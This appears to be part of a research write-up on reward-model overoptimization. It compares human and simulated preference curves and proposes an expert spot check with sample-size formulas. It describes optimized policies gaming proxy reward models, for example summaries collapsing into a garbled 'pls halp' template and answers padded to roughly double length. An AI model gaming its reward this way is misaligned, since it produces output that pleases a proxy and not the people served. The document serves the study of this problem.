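Stiennon and colleagues measured pressure curves with human labellers in 2020, before anyone used a gold model for this purpose. They trained PPO policies against an early reward model with different KL penalties, and the resulting curve rose and then fell. A policy at a KL of 250 nats still gave the gist of each post, but its summaries had collapsed into a garbled template that often ended in "pls halp".

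They also tested best-of-n with n up to 2,048. At the same average proxy reward, labellers found summaries from best-of-n and PPO similar in quality, although PPO had moved further from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues later found a similar pattern with a gold model, so the human and synthetic results match on this point as well as on the rise and fall.

The team also measured agreement on pairs of summaries written by the same policy. The optimized policy in this table was 14 nats from its starting point, and labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, so the optimization pressure was moderate.

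| Agreement between | Before optimization | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model and a labeller | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Smaller reward model and a labeller | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| Two labellers | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| The two reward models | 78.8% | 71.4% |

The policy was optimized against the larger reward model, so the smaller one served much like a gold model. The smaller model's agreement with labellers still fell by 10 points. Agreement between labellers fell by about as much, although that figure has a standard error of 5.9 points. The optimized summaries may have been harder to tell apart, so a fall in a gold model's agreement with people is hard to interpret without measuring how well people agree with each other.

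The two reward models agreed with each other more often than either agreed with a labeller. Noise in individual human judgements explains some of this difference, but the models were also trained on the same labels. High agreement between two reward models therefore doesn't show that either agrees with people.

### Simulated curves beside human ones

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared human and simulated curves directly. They trained and evaluated policies with preferences from crowdworkers, and then with preferences from two kinds of simulated annotator. One was a single GPT-4 prompt, and the other was a pool of 13 annotators built from several language models and prompts, with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random.

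Before the flips, both simulators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about 65% of the time, and another crowdworker did so 66% of the time. But only the noisy pool reproduced the pattern seen with human labels, where win rates rose and then fell as optimization increased. The single GPT-4 prompt showed no decline. It also rated best-of-1,024 far above PPO, while people preferred PPO, giving it a win rate of 55.1% against a reference model, compared with 50.7% for best-of-1,024.

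Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which a policy can then exploit. A single human label differed from a majority vote 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the GPT-4 prompt and 43% for the pool with flipped labels. Randomly flipping labels seemed to produce some overoptimization on its own.

Deterministic gold labels call for caution because they are perfectly consistent, unlike human labels. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization even with deterministic labels. But if gold reward never falls in a run that uses them, it might still fall with human labels, which is another reason to repeat the run with noisy labels.

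A simulator can reproduce the shape of the human curve without reproducing human preferences. PPO training with the noisy pool raised the simulated win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. When people judged the answers, the trained policy won 43% of comparisons, compared with 44% for the starting policy, 50% for a policy trained with the less realistic GPT-4 prompt, and 55% for one trained with human labels.

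Rankings of methods transferred better. The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98 across all the systems and 0.94 across only those the team had trained. But human win rates for the team's own models ranged from 38% to 55%, so these correlations are weak evidence that a simulator can rank two proxies whose policies are nearly tied.

Human labels can also share a bias with the models. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers, and best-of-16 lengthened the average answer from 278 to 570 characters. Checking a gold model against hurried crowdworkers could therefore miss the padding problem in the example above.

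### Agreement checks in recent experiments

Wang and colleagues, who trained policies against accuracy-matched proxies, checked their gold reward more thoroughly than most. Besides the 91.4% agreement between their two gold models, they measured how often outside judges agreed with gold. Two Gemma 4 models, from a different family than the gold models and policies, agreed with the averaged gold reward on 85.4% and 86.4% of 444 calibration pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with gold on 87.0% of the pairs it decided. On many others, it changed its choice when the order of the answers was swapped, and counting these as half agreement lowers the figure to about 79%. All these judges are language models, so the checks would not detect a bias that language models share.

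The same experiment shows that policies with equal gold reward can look different to an outside judge. In some runs, the team checked training responses that one proxy scored much higher than another did. They replaced the proxy score with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy score had been too far above it. The final gold reward averaged 1.67 standard deviations both with and without these checks. But the Gemma judges preferred answers from policies trained with the checks to the starting policy's answers in 73.1% of comparisons, compared with 66.6% for policies trained without them. Either the gold scores failed to reflect a real difference or the judges were biased, and only human judgements could settle which.

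Retraining the reward model still helped when Ackermann and colleagues replaced the gold model with GPT-4.1 Nano, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular gold model. But GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final answers, so any bias it has would raise the measured win rate, much as in the test with a single GPT-4 prompt.

Raychev and colleagues compared their gold judge with Reddit votes only on human-written stories, and they caution that its 79% agreement there doesn't show that it can reliably judge stories written by an optimized policy. They suggest measuring how often the gold judge agrees with the original model it was trained from, first on human-written stories and then on stories from early and late in policy training. If the two models agree more on the late stories, the gold judge may be reverting to the original model's preferences, which proxies from the same model family may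 share. The team didn't run this test, but it needs no human labels and would be a useful first check.

### A gold model in an unfamiliar domain

A domain test relies on the gold model in a domain where labels are scarce, and the gold model may have been trained on few labels from that domain. LeVine and colleagues tested a small English-trained reward model, and its accuracy fell by about eight points when they translated both prompts and responses. A larger gold model might lose less accuracy, but an experimenter can't assume that it loses none.

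In the English-to-German design, this could create a false reversal. Suppose an adapted proxy correctly learns that German customers expect formal letters, while a gold model trained mostly on English chats gives formal letters low scores for sounding stiff. As optimization makes the letters more formal, gold reward falls and the adapted proxy falls behind the source-only one, even though German readers would think the letters were improving.

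The target-labelled proxy has the opposite advantage because it trains on the gold model's German labels. It learns the gold model's mistakes on German text and scores well for repeating them. This can exaggerate the room for improvement and make adaptation appear to recover less of it than it does.

The design already includes a check that two gold models agree about as often on German pairs as on English ones. This check can reveal erratic scores, but not mistakes that both models make. It uses responses from before optimization, so the experimenter should repeat it on responses from the peak and the end of the curve.

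### A spot check with experts

A more reliable check is to ask people who know the target domain. For the German test, they should be fluent in German and familiar with the subjects of the prompts.

1. Choose three levels of pressure: the starting policy, the peak of the gold curve and the highest pressure tested. If the curve has no peak, use a point halfway along.
2. At each level, collect pairs of responses to the same prompt. For reinforcement learning, sample twice from the same checkpoint. For best-of-n, split the 256 stored responses into two halves and take the proxy's favourite from each, which gives two best-of-128 responses.
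3. Select pairs so that the gaps in gold score are similar at all three levels. Otherwise agreement could fall just because the optimized responses are closer in quality.
4. Have two experts judge each pair independently, without seeing the scores or knowing which policy wrote the responses. Mix the three levels in every batch.
5. At each level, compute how often the gold model agrees with an expert and how often the experts agree with each other.

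Stiennon and colleagues also included comparisons between baseline and reference summaries in most batches. A shift over time in the labellers' preference between the two would have shown that their standards were changing.

The number of pairs depends on the smallest fall worth detecting. If agreement drops from $a_1$ to $a_2$, the number needed at each level for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level is about

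$$m = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[a_1(1-a_1) + a_2(1-a_2)\big]}{(a_1-a_2)^2}.$$

Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% takes about 350 pairs per level, or 1,050 in all. Detecting a fall from 85% to 75% takes about 250 per level. With 100 pairs per level, the chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% is about one in three.

These figures assume one expert per pair and don't correct for changes in how often experts agree with each other. Measuring the gold model's fall relative to the experts' agreement takes about 420 pairs per level, if experts agree with each other 70% of the time at every level. With two experts per pair and three levels, that comes to 2,520 judgements, or 84 hours at two minutes each.

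Pairs from a single level can miss a bias that affects every response at that level. In the padding example, two very heavily optimized answers are equally padded, so the gold model may still pick the one with better content. The experts should therefore also compare responses across policies. One set of 200 pairs can compare responses from the peak with responses from the highest pressure, and another 200 can compare the adapted proxy's policy with the source-only proxy's policy at high pressure. Each set has about an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference. With one expert per pair, the two sets take about 13 hours in total, so a team with little expert time should start with them.

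If the gold model agrees less with experts at high pressure while the experts still agree with each other, the curve is unreliable there, and the experimenter should report it only up to the last level where agreement held. If the experts also agree less with each other, the responses may have become harder to tell apart, and more experts per pair would help. If gold reward shows a reversal but the experts clearly prefer the adapted proxy's policy, the reversal is probably an error in the gold model.
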